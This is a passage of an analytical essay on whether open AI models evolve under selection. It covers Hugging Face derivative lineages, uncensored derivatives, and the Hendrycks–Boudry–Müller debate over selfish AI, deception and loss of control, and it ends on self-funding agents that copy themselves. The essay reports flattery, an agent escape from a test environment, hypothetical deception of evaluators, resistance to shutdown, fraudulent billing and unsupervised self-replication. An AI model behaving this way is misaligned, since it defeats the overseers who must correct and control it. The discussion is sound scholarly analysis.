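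Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. People who upload a derivative can tag it with its parent and the method they used. Laufer and colleagues followed these tags from child to parent until they reached a model with no parent, which became the root of a family tree.

One family tree begins with an IBM language model and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model has 18 children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are compressed versions. Only two of them, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

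These trees miss some relatives because they rely on uploaders' tags. They also show models that a company trained separately at different sizes as unrelated, even when the models share a name.

To measure how similar two relatives are, Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights. They compared metadata, the short text on Hugging Face that lists a model's licence, languages, task and other properties, and treated it as the model's DNA. They turned each text into a list of numbers, one for each term, which is higher the more often the term appears in that text and the rarer it is elsewhere. The similarity of two models with lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

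(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The similarity score equals 1 when two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Laufer and colleagues calculated it for samples of parents and children, siblings, cousins and more distant relatives. They used only fine-tunes because compressed versions and adapters rarely have children and merges have several parents.

Members of a family were much more alike than models picked at random, and similarity generally fell with more generations between them. But siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a parent has 20 traits and each child changes 4 of them at random. A child shares 80% of its traits with its parent, but two siblings share only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), because two sets of changes separate them. If every child changed the same 4 traits in the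 same way, siblings would be identical and each would still share 80% with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and have a direction.

### Which traits drifted

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them. The change was usually from a restrictive licence, often one written by a company such as Google or Meta, to a permissive one. They arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. Random changes would have followed any order about half the time. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's terms, but derivatives that changed licence most often switched to Apache and MIT, which have no such rule. Some of these changes may breach the parent's licence.

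Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes were overwhelmingly towards English. The declared task changed in 23% of pairs, typically from basic processing of text or speech towards generating text and then towards classification. Derivatives' documentation was about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derivatives had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

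Automatically generated text may be a simpler explanation for some of the likeness between siblings. Fine-tuners who use the same software get the same tags and templates, so two siblings can have similar metadata even if their weights differ a lot. Laufer and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures and on the full documentation and got broadly the same result, but the texts they compared have the same problem.

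They suggest that the drift reflects pressures such as a strong market for English products. However, a consistent change from parent to child belongs to the second term of Price's equation, which covers changes between a variant and its successor, and is not selection. If ten people each fine-tune a multilingual model on English text, all ten children may handle only English well, even though no English model has outcompeted a multilingual one. Evidence of selection would be that English-only models later had more children than multilingual ones.

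### What should count as offspring?

The simplest measure of a model's success is its number of derivatives. Other measures are downloads, either of the model or of its whole family, and how much people use it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares all three for about 1,500 open language models and their derivatives.

The two measures give similar results when models are grouped by country. In early 2026, Chinese models were the parents of about 70% of new derivatives and processed over 70% of the tokens that the leading open models handled on OpenRouter.

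Derivative and download counts rank model families differently from token shares on OpenRouter. Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 and had 942 million downloads by March. Meta's Llama was second in downloads, with 476 million, and accounted for 11% of new derivatives. Yet Llama's share of OpenRouter tokens had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August that year. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Xiaomi led OpenRouter in January 2026, with 31.1% and 27.2% of tokens. Xiaomi's share came from a model released in December that had no comparable presence in the download figures.

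The OpenRouter figures include only the ten most-used open models each month, so zero for Llama means that no Llama model made the top ten. Still, the model families people build on can clearly differ from the ones they use. Size is probably part of the reason. Hobbyists can fine-tune a small model on their own computers, but DeepSeek's most popular models need expensive hardware, so few of their many users modify them.

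Download counts are also imperfect. Hugging Face counts each request for a model's files, including requests from automatic tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers may add only one. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted at most one download per user per day to reduce the distortion from repeated requests. They measured downloads both with and without counting a derivative's downloads towards its parent, as a biologist might count grandchildren. They preferred downloads to OpenRouter data, which they considered skewed towards models that customers cannot easily buy access to elsewhere. No measure covers what people run on private machines.

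Most published models attract little interest. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The top 2,875 models accounted for 49.6%. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues found that only 66,909 (7%) of 967,002 models that were at least six months old and 300 megabytes in size had two or more likes. Among those 66,909, rankings by likes and by downloads had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means the same order. An older study, *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024), found that 61% of 45,588 text classification models had no downloads in a month.

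These studies mix derivatives with original models, so they do not give the exact share of derivatives that nobody uses. That share is probably large, because uploading a derivative takes very little effort. Even after Lambert and Brand left out derivatives with five or fewer downloads, their count for June 2024 contained a spike that was mostly spam.

Biologists have a similar problem with animals that produce thousands of young, most of which die, so they often count only the young that survive to breed. By that rule, IBM's model has two offspring instead of 18, and unused derivatives don't count. But the rule also excludes most compressed versions, which many people run but which rarely have descendants, much as worker ants do much of a colony's work but rarely breed.

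I think derivatives that have their own derivatives are the best measure of descent, since inheritance continues only through them. They are a poor guide to a model's influence on the world. Use is a better guide, though it is harder to measure.

### What passes from parent to child

Selection has lasting effects only if derivatives keep the traits that led people to choose their parents. How much a derivative inherits depends partly on how it was made. A compressed version usually behaves much like the original with a slight loss of quality, while heavy fine-tuning can replace the parent's skills. The blogger bturtel argues in *Darwin’s LLMs* that modified models retain most of their parents' traits unless fine-tuning overwrites them. This is plausible, but the post does not measure it. The metadata that Laufer and colleagues used cannot settle it either, because a model's licence and tags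 can change independently of its weights and behaviour.

Changing one behaviour can disturb others. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper, compares models from the Gemma and Qwen families with derivatives that refuse fewer requests. In both families, the derivatives made more optimistic predictions than their parents, but the Gemma derivatives expressed less confidence and the Qwen derivatives expressed more. A person who picks a derivative because it refuses less may therefore also get unintended changes in how it makes decisions.

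### Traits that move between families

In a family tree, every model has one parent and inherits its traits from that parent. Two common practices break this pattern.

A merged model has at least two parents, which may come from different families, so a family with merges is no longer a tree. Laufer and colleagues compare merging to sexual reproduction. They expect that if merges became common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in a single connected network, but merges are still much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

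Developers can also train one model on text that another has written, which is called distillation. DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, and by May 2026 one of the Qwen versions had 24.7 million downloads. That model started from Qwen's weights but learned its way of reasoning from R1, so a family tree based only on weights would miss R1's influence.

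Training on another model's output may pass on more than the developer intends. bturtel describes an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The researchers did not see this effect when the two models started from different base models, so hidden preferences would pass mainly between closely related models, while the skills visible in a model's answers can pass to any model trained on them. bturtel's suggestion that traits could spread this way through text on the internet, much faster than by reproduction, therefore goes too far.

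Sideways transfer weakens the comparison with a branching tree because a trait can spread even if the models that have it aren't copied more often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a habit of flattering users, and developers train 50 of the other 900 on their output. If those 50 pick up the habit, its share rises from 10% to 15%, although nobody has copied or removed any models. The replicator equation would need an extra term for these conversions, as it does for copying errors. Ancestry also becomes a poor guide to a model's traits, and withdrawing the family where a trait began doesn't remove it from other families.

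None of this rules out evolution. Bacteria of different species exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance, and still evolve by natural selection. bturtel, following Dawkins, argues that what gets copied is a model's traits and patterns of weights, rather than the whole model. Distillation fits only the part about traits, because it can preserve a behaviour in a model from another family, which stores that behaviour in different weights.

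### Derivatives that refuse less

Developers usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some people publish derivatives that refuse less. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) has the best evidence on how these derivatives spread, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 of them on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions, or 2.4 per derivative. Other people make most of the compressed versions. Only 24% of those who make the derivatives also repackage models, and three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. Offspring are unevenly distributed here too. One maker's 192 models led to about 1,800 compressed versions, or nine each.

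10a Labs also found 1,643 GitHub projects that use or recommend these models. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. 10a Labs classified 25% of the projects as openly malicious, with purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous. A language model sorted the projects and no person checked its accuracy, so these figures are approximate.

The number of such derivatives did not determine how much people built on them. Monthly production rose from about 89 to about 338 after November 2025, when new software made derivatives easier to create. New projects on GitHub had already started to increase faster in mid-2025, when compressed models became easier to install. One model family powers 30% of the projects, mainly because a popular download service offers it by default.

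It is hard to tell how many people use these models. 10a Labs found 12,360 derivatives, compressed versions, merges and related datasets, equivalent to less than 0.5% of the 2.67 million models that Wu and colleagues found on Hugging Face at about the same time. The GitHub projects average about seven stars, which are roughly like bookmarks, so most are probably small. But 10a Labs did not cover other sharing sites or private use, and one malicious program can harm many people without being popular.

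A weaker tendency to refuse can be a selfish trait when people copy a model because it will help them defraud others, since the trait then spreads by harming the victims. Even then, people choose which models to copy, as they chose which dogs to breed for fighting.

### Nobody can recall published weights

Withdrawing a published model is much harder than retiring a private one, because people who have downloaded the files can keep them and upload them again under other names. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three large accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed versions, but 10a Labs reports that copies of them persist elsewhere.

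Recall is least practical for small models. About 41% of the models in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. The largest models need expensive machines, so companies that rent out computing power could still refuse to run them. Hugging Face could slow the supply of new compressed versions by closing a few busy accounts, but it could not recall existing copies.

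The table applies the five tests of control to derivatives. It separates those a developer keeps on its own platform, such as a customer's fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, from those made from public weights.

| | Who fixes the measure of success? | Who does the copying? | Who supplies the resources? | Who can end a lineage? | Can the selected things change their selector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
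| A derivative on the developer's platform | The customer, within the developer's rules | The developer's software | The customer pays, and the developer provides the machines | The developer | In part, by influencing the people who use it |
| A derivative of public weights | Nobody overall: each maker picks a parent, and each user picks a model | People, some with automated tools | Whoever runs it, and the sites that host the files | Nobody | In part, by influencing users, and because popular families become easier to build on |

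Thousands of people make public derivatives, with no common standard and no owner who can recall them, which is why some writers compare open models to an ecology. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion the derivatives are still domesticated, because people decide which models to copy and change. Unless an agent can copy its own weights, a lineage stops growing when people lose interest in it. Hugging Face reports that engagement with open models peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Anyone who has kept the files can still restart a lineage.

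## The argument that market competition already favours selfish AI

People choose which AI models to build, buy and modify, but competition could push everyone towards the same bad choices. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it probably will. His paper began a dispute that reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026.

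### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises.

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on AI models.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
3. Competition keeps developers from selecting against those traits.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future once they are more intelligent than people. He doesn't think this is certain, since worldwide coordination could weaken the competition that favours selfish agents.

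Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Users want different things from AI, so he expects many agents with different goals and skills. Developers adapt older models, train new ones on their output and reuse successful designs, so successors resemble predecessors. Some designs also spread more than others, as Hendrycks illustrates with web browsers. Google's Chrome drew users away from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft moved to a new browser based on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread through a rival's product, not just through new versions of Chrome.

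Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the conditions. This establishes little, however, because a kennel of spaniels meets them too.

Hendrycks supports the claim about selfishness with examples from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again, and by one estimate such killings cause a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would become less common as the killers' genes spread. Animals do help their relatives, and sometimes others that help them in return. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from advanced AIs, which would not be related to people and would have little need of their help.

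He then considers what would help an AI spread, such as being useful or merely seeming useful. A company will hesitate to switch off an AI that runs much of its daily business, so that AI is likely to last longer than one that is easy to remove. Weak rules can also help. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better in general.

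Hendrycks defines selfishness very widely, as behaviour that spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the intention. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a worker jobless often fits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even includes AIs that help people build more intelligent systems if those systems are harder to interpret. A mechanical loom that put weavers out of work would also qualify, though it could not resist being switched off. The catastrophe that Hendrycks fears depends on narrower traits, such as deceiving overseers, preventing shutdown and gathering resources, and job losses are not evidence that selection favours these traits.

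The premise about competition rests partly on the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, received only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. It also learned other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent such answers. Hendrycks argues that developers gave up control at each step because they were competing for performance.

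Hendrycks expects human oversight to decline in the same way. A company may check its AI's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months, and then stop checking to save money. Rivals that keep checking will have higher costs. War could create stronger pressure. He imagines leaders who are certain they will lose unless they give their AI systems more autonomy, and who accept a 10% chance of losing control of those systems.

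The history is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they will end up with selfish models, since an opaque model can still be obedient. Opacity mainly makes selfish traits harder to notice, and developers can't deliberately remove a trait they haven't noticed.

### Two senses of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first requires only Lewontin's conditions, which a breeder's choice can satisfy because they don't specify why some variants leave more descendants. The second is blind selection, in which nobody chooses, and the tendency towards selfishness comes from this kind. Showing that AI models meet the conditions therefore doesn't show that the models will become selfish.

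Hendrycks acknowledges the distinction in an appendix but sets it aside as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that evolution occurs either way, but point out that the distinction matters greatly for predicting traits, which is the purpose of Hendrycks's argument.

Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated, since humans control its reproduction. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. They also quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that don't do what people want to die out quickly, while those that serve people slightly better multiply.

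Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that whether breeding should count as natural selection is a matter of definition. The gap in Hendrycks's argument remains either way. He can close it only by showing that developers who select against selfish traits lose out to competitors, so that their intentions hardly matter. His whole argument then depends on the premise about competition.

Boudry and Friederich add that AI evolves differently from wild organisms because traits pass sideways between companies and engineers make large, planned changes. Both facts limit how much natural selection can explain, but they don't stop harmful traits from spreading and may even speed it up.

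### Aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich then ask whether competition has made other risky technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards, and neglecting safety can ruin an airline. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

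Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive.

These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety, and they suggest why. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash, so they have a reason to avoid a careless airline. People who live near a reactor can't make it safer by changing their electricity supplier, so they depend much more on regulation. Some AI harms resemble a plane crash, because a company whose agent deletes its files can switch to another developer. Others fall on outsiders, as when a user flattered by a model doesn't apologise to someone they wronged. Developers then have little commercial reason to remove the trait and may have a reason to keep it.

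Boudry and Friederich admit two further differences between reactors and AI. Reactor regulators can write rules against known failures, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core, but nobody can list every way a general-purpose AI might cause harm. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand deep learning models.

Neither difference makes selection blind, in their view. Developers and regulators will run many tests on an AI with many uses, and breeders selected for traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This argument is convincing for traits that testers look for. But OpenAI ran many tests on its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, and none measured flattery.

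### What both sides say about feral AI

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly blind selection among AIs would be dangerous. They use a thought experiment from Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory inside a walled jungle. The winners get to copy themselves, and each generation is smarter and deadlier. After many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They can't rule out that someone will set up a contest like this on purpose, or that AIs will escape human control by accident.

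Boudry later went further and wrote that AIs will plausibly reproduce in the wild at some point. He expects an arms race with defenders, as has happened with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. But most computer viruses don't mutate, and human programmers do most of the adapting on both sides. A feral AI that could rewrite itself would adapt without a programmer, which weakens the comparison.

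As a similar defence, Hendrycks and Boudry recommend using cooperative AIs against selfish ones. Hendrycks calls an alliance of cooperative AIs a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's term for a power that keeps the peace, and warns that its members might collude against people.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that an AI outside human control might plan its own successors, so its evolution still wouldn't be blind. That may be true, but it's hardly reassuring, because the AI would choose its successors' traits to suit its own aims. It might want traits that are harmful to people, much as breeders of fighting dogs want aggressive ones.

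### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller (who studies the evolution of viruses), Luc Steels (an AI researcher) and Eörs Szathmáry (a theoretical biologist) took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to the distinction between imposed and implicit fitness.

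Müller and colleagues hold a position between the earlier two. They think that AI development is moving towards an ecosystem, but they don't claim, as Hendrycks does, that market competition already amounts to Darwinian selection. They also think AI could be dangerous without human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects.

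They think Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals is falsely reassuring because of the number of people selecting models, the users who modify them after release, and the kind of trait developers want.

### Do many breeders make an ecology?

Müller and colleagues object that domestication assumes central control. When developers publish weights, anyone can copy and modify a model cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions succeed. They think this process looks more like ecology than animal husbandry.

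Boudry answers that breeding by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from countless separate and often unconscious decisions, without a central programme. He adds that breeders with different tastes pull a species in different directions, so having many selectors makes it less likely that one type of AI, such as a dominance-seeking one, will take over.

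Both sides agree that people copy the models and that no one person is in charge, so the choice between "breeders" and "ecology" is largely a matter of wording. But the two sides predict different patterns. If Boudry is right, open models should diversify. If the pressures that Müller and colleagues describe are strong, models from unrelated developers should come to share the same harmful traits.

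Models can diversify in some traits while shifting in the same direction in others, because variety among the people who modify them protects against a trait only where their preferences differ. Suppose half of these people want a model to be blunter and half want it to be gentler, but nine in ten want it to refuse fewer requests. Its descendants will split into blunt and gentle branches, but both will refuse less than the original model did.

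The evidence from Hugging Face is mixed. Derivatives moved in a common direction in their licences and languages, which completely independent tastes would not produce. But derivatives with weakened refusals, together with their compressed versions, make up less than 0.5% of the models there, which fits Boudry's prediction that no single harmful type will take over. Even so small a share could still do harm, since a fraudster needs only one variant.

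### Can later users undo a developer's selection?

Müller and colleagues argue that even if a developer selects for obedience, others continue the selection after release. Social media platforms may favour models that hold people's attention, spammers may favour models that get past filters, and attackers want models that are good at attacking. Selfish traits that the developer removed could return this way.

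Boudry accepts that this can happen but denies that it is blind selection. He argues that a criminal who picks a model for fraud is a breeder with criminal aims, and that the harm comes from those aims. He also rejects the word "selfish" for such traits, because the breeder's aims already fully explain them.

The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. The trait spreads and people suffer whether or not anyone calls it selfish. The mechanism does matter for the remedy, because police can arrest a criminal who breeds for the trait, but there is no one to arrest when an ecosystem favours it.

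A small number of later users can undo much of a developer's work. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and a derivative refuses only 5%. If half of the people who make such requests switch to the derivative, the refusal rate across those requests falls to 51.5%. Almost everyone else still uses the original, but they weren't making harmful requests.

### Does selecting for intelligence erode control?

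Müller and colleagues argue that breeders have mostly selected for traits like fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect their ability to control an animal. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, and humans control other species largely because humans are cleverer. If developers succeed in breeding cleverer AI, they would therefore close the gap in intelligence that control depends on.

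The comparison with animals needs correcting because dog breeders selected for docility alongside the other traits they wanted. The institute's press release also says that thousands of years of breeding made domestic species more controllable, which would be strange if breeders had selected only traits unrelated to control. AI developers could likewise try to select for docility alongside other traits.

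Boudry replies that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and that these computers now far exceed the best human players but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance must come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers show that skill need not bring a wish to dominate, but they are an easy case because a chess program can only choose moves, and its skill is useless for getting around its operators. An agent that writes code and uses the internet could use those same abilities to get past a restriction. One reader answered Boudry by citing a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. A weaker system could not have done this, so the incident supports the claim that capability makes control harder. It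 isn't evidence that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, or that selection over generations had made them selfish.

Price's equation helps clarify the dispute. When developers or customers favour capable models, average obedience changes according to the covariance between growth and obedience. If the two are unrelated, as in chess programs, average obedience stays the same. If more capable models tend to be less obedient, average obedience falls, even though nobody has selected against it.

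Suppose three models start with equal numbers of users, which are multiplied by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 each round, and the models exceed their instructions in 1%, 1.5% and 2% of tasks respectively. The average rate across users is 1.5% at first and about 1.8% after ten rounds, because the fastest-growing model exceeds its instructions most often. If the three rates are reversed, the average falls to about 1.2%.

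Boudry expects the covariance to favour obedience. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored steadily better on alignment tests. Müller and colleagues expect a trade-off between a model's usefulness and its controllability. This is the clearest case in the dispute where the two sides predict different traits, and repeated measurements of both capability and obedience could show which side is right.

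People can also weaken control without changing the model. An agent that must ask before every action is safer but slower, so its owner may let it act alone. Hendrycks's prediction that companies will drop their checks could come true even if models became more obedient.

### What a breeder can see

Better scores are only as informative as the tests that produce them. Boudry summarised his criticisms in a letter to PNAS, and on 2 July Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even well-meaning human breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, much as a breeder sees an animal but not its genes. Such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

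If a model fails disastrously in one task out of a million, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. After release, 100 million tasks would produce about 100 disasters. A developer who compared this model in testing with one without the fault would usually see no difference, and so could not select against the fault.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that developers will probably have to rely on behaviour when selecting models and that this is "not without risk", but he points out that all breeders did so until recently. That is a fair answer to the claim that such selection is blind, but it is less useful for judging how much damage a fault could do. A dog with an unpredictable temper may bite a few people, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, and thousands of copies may be running at once. Potatoes are a better comparison, because growers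 multiply a variety from its tubers, so a hidden poison would reach every field planted with it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens when humans penalise self-directed AIs but sometimes misjudge them. It finds that errors raise the penalty needed to keep self-direction from spreading. As a simplified example, suppose self-directed models grow 10 percentage points faster than compliant ones, and developers cut the growth of the models they judge to be self-directed. With perfect detection, any penalty above 10 points is enough. If developers catch only 60% of the self-directed models and wrongly penalise 10% of the compliant ones, the penalty narrows the average growth gap by only half its size, so it must exceed 20 points.

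The model also includes a type that appears aligned to evaluators and so avoids the penalty, however large it is. Developers would need a better test to catch this type. Hendrycks suggests looking for deception in the internal workings of neural networks, which would be closer to checking an animal's genes. He warns that the networks may be too complex for people to understand.

### Where would deception come from?

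Boudry and Friederich consider it circular to say that AIs will evolve selfishness by hiding it from their breeders, because an AI that hides selfish aims must already have them. For natural selection to produce this deceptive selfishness, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last without developers ever noticing and selecting against the change. They see no good reason to expect this. They don't deny that deceptive AI could arise in other ways, but they set those aside because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

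This is a sound objection to an evolutionary explanation, but deception would still be a danger if training produced it directly. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, however it arises, gives an AI leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities.

Boudry answers that present language models only appear to deceive. They learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a human character might, just as they can profess love in a romantic story. A moth whose wings imitate something else benefits because the imitation helps spread its genes. He argues that a deployed model gets no similar benefit, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

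He is right about a single running instance, which has no descendants, but too confident about lines of models. Users' ratings helped to make GPT-4o more flattering, and people in experiments were more willing to return to a flattering model, so a model's success can depend on false impressions it gives people. Whether to call this deception is partly a question of words, but the prediction is that models which please people by misleading them will gain users unless somebody notices and intervenes.

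### Precaution

Some of the PNAS exchange is more about policy than evolution. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration stated for environmental protection. It holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want governments to regulate AI now because some experts consider the collapse of human society a possible outcome.

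Boudry thinks the principle ignores the harm that going without a technology can cause. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the use of fossil fuels and caused tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that catastrophic, irreversible risks may justify special caution. Despite his optimism about evolution, he also supports the strictest practical proposal in the debate, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

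### Who is responsible?

Evolutionary language can also make a decision sound like a natural event. If a company trains a chatbot to keep lonely people talking, saying that selection favoured an engaging model leaves out the managers who chose that goal and the engineers who built the model. Boudry's point that cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies wanted profits applies here too. A regulator who thinks in terms of evolution may try to contain a natural force instead of fining the company responsible.

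Hendrycks argues that people should counteract evolutionary forces through regulation and better design, and he criticises technologists who welcome the replacement of humans by AI as a natural next step. Still, his history of AI includes many human choices. Researchers at particular companies preferred opaque models that worked better, and they could have chosen more transparent ones that worked less well.

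The evolutionary description remains useful because holding each developer responsible for its own choice doesn't remove the competitive pressure on all of them. Hendrycks compares the problem to overfishing, where each crew gains by catching more although no crew wants the fish to disappear. The crews are still responsible for their catch, but a quota is more likely than blame to prevent overfishing.

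The GPT-4o update shows how the two descriptions fit together. Flattery grew because it covaried with users' approval, and OpenAI let it grow by deciding to train on that approval. A full account includes both, because the decision makes OpenAI responsible and the covariance explains why another company might make the same mistake.

### Replacing the labels with thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that followed the exchange, try to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems usable by regulators. They find it helpful but hard to enforce without measurements. They would have regulators assess five properties of an AI system:

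- whether it can copy itself or start new instances on its own;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it has ways to vary, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting itself;
- what selects among the variants, including rewards, benchmarks, market performance, survival and evasion;
- what it can reach, such as cloud computers, robots or the internet.

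A change in any of these would be more informative than an argument about whether the label "ecology" fits. However, the item on selection combines two very different cases: selection by benchmark scores, which people design, and selection by survival, which nobody designs. A commercial model that a developer improves every few months has heredity, variation and selection by the market, yet the developer still controls its copying. Rana and Singh's proposed limits on release make the difference clearer, because they would ban agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own and from deploying themselves without supervision. Rana and Singh also want developers to record each system's lineage and run shutdown tests specified in advance.

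## Agents that earn, pay for compute and copy themselves

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can "become a lineage." An agent that earns money seems a likely candidate, since it could pay for computers to run its own descendants. But earning does not by itself change who selects the agent, because that depends on who keeps the money and who decides what to copy.

### Three ways to run the same agent

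An agent that keeps the books for small shops can be called a funded agent if its owner pays for the model, server and accounts it uses. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts funded agents on the lowest of four levels of independence, because the owner can stop one by closing the program or cancelling its passwords.

The earning agent charges the shops, pays its running costs from the fees and sends the rest to its owner, who sets its objective and holds the secret keys to its funds. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of design fiction built around an invented technical standard from 2035, starts with an agent of this kind.

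A self-copying agent keeps the fees it earns. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server and starts a copy of itself there without anyone approving the purchase. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes a project along these lines called Automaton, which a 21-year-old developer announced in February 2026. Each agent starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, which it can spend from without a bank. It pays for its servers and processing from the wallet and stops when the balance reaches zero. If it makes a profit, it can use some of the money to fund a copy that has its own wallet. This account comes from the developer and describes the design rather than results.

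| | Who fixes the measure of success? | Who does the copying? | Who supplies the resources? | Who can end a lineage? | Can the selected things change their selector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded agent | The owner | The owner | The owner | The owner | Slightly, by pleasing the owner |
| Earning agent | The owner, mostly by profit | The owner | Customers, though the owner controls the money | The owner, while holding the keys | In part, if the owner comes to depend on the income |
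| Self-copying agent | Nobody | The agent | Customers, or whoever it takes from | Nobody outright, though hosts and model providers can stop individual copies | Yes: customers, rivals and defenders all respond to it |

An agent that earns money is still domesticated, like a dairy cow. Her milk is worth more than her feed, but the farmer sells it and decides which cows to breed from. The farmer can choose not to keep the calves of a cow that gives a lot of milk but kicks everyone who comes near.

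Suppose one version of the bookkeeping agent earns $10 a day honestly and another earns $12 by also billing shops for work it has not done. An owner who checks the accounts can shut down the dishonest version and copy the honest one, giving up $2 a day. If both versions copy themselves, the extra $2 pays for more copies of the dishonest version, so it spreads. An owner might prefer the extra money, but then a person has chosen the trait, as breeders do with fighting dogs.

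An owner can lose control of an agent even if the agent itself doesn't change. Hu and Fangting imagine an owner who dies or loses the keys to an agent that runs on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers so that no single one can alter or stop it. The agent keeps trading and paying its bills, and the market keeps rewarding some of its behaviour, but nobody notices or corrects any changes. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can revive it by sending more. An ownerless agent that cannot copy itself may run for years, but it cannot start a population.

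Some projects fall between agents that earn money and agents that copy themselves. In Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, agents issue digital coins to raise money for their running costs. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may have two offspring once the total value of its coin reaches a fixed threshold, and the coin's holders vote on the offspring's traits. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes the selection as coming from markets, online attention and other agents, not from benchmarks. That is true of the coin's price, but a person chose the threshold and investors select traits as a breeder would, so Spore.fun resembles Avida with its bonuses more than it resembles Tierra.

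### Which conditions are necessary

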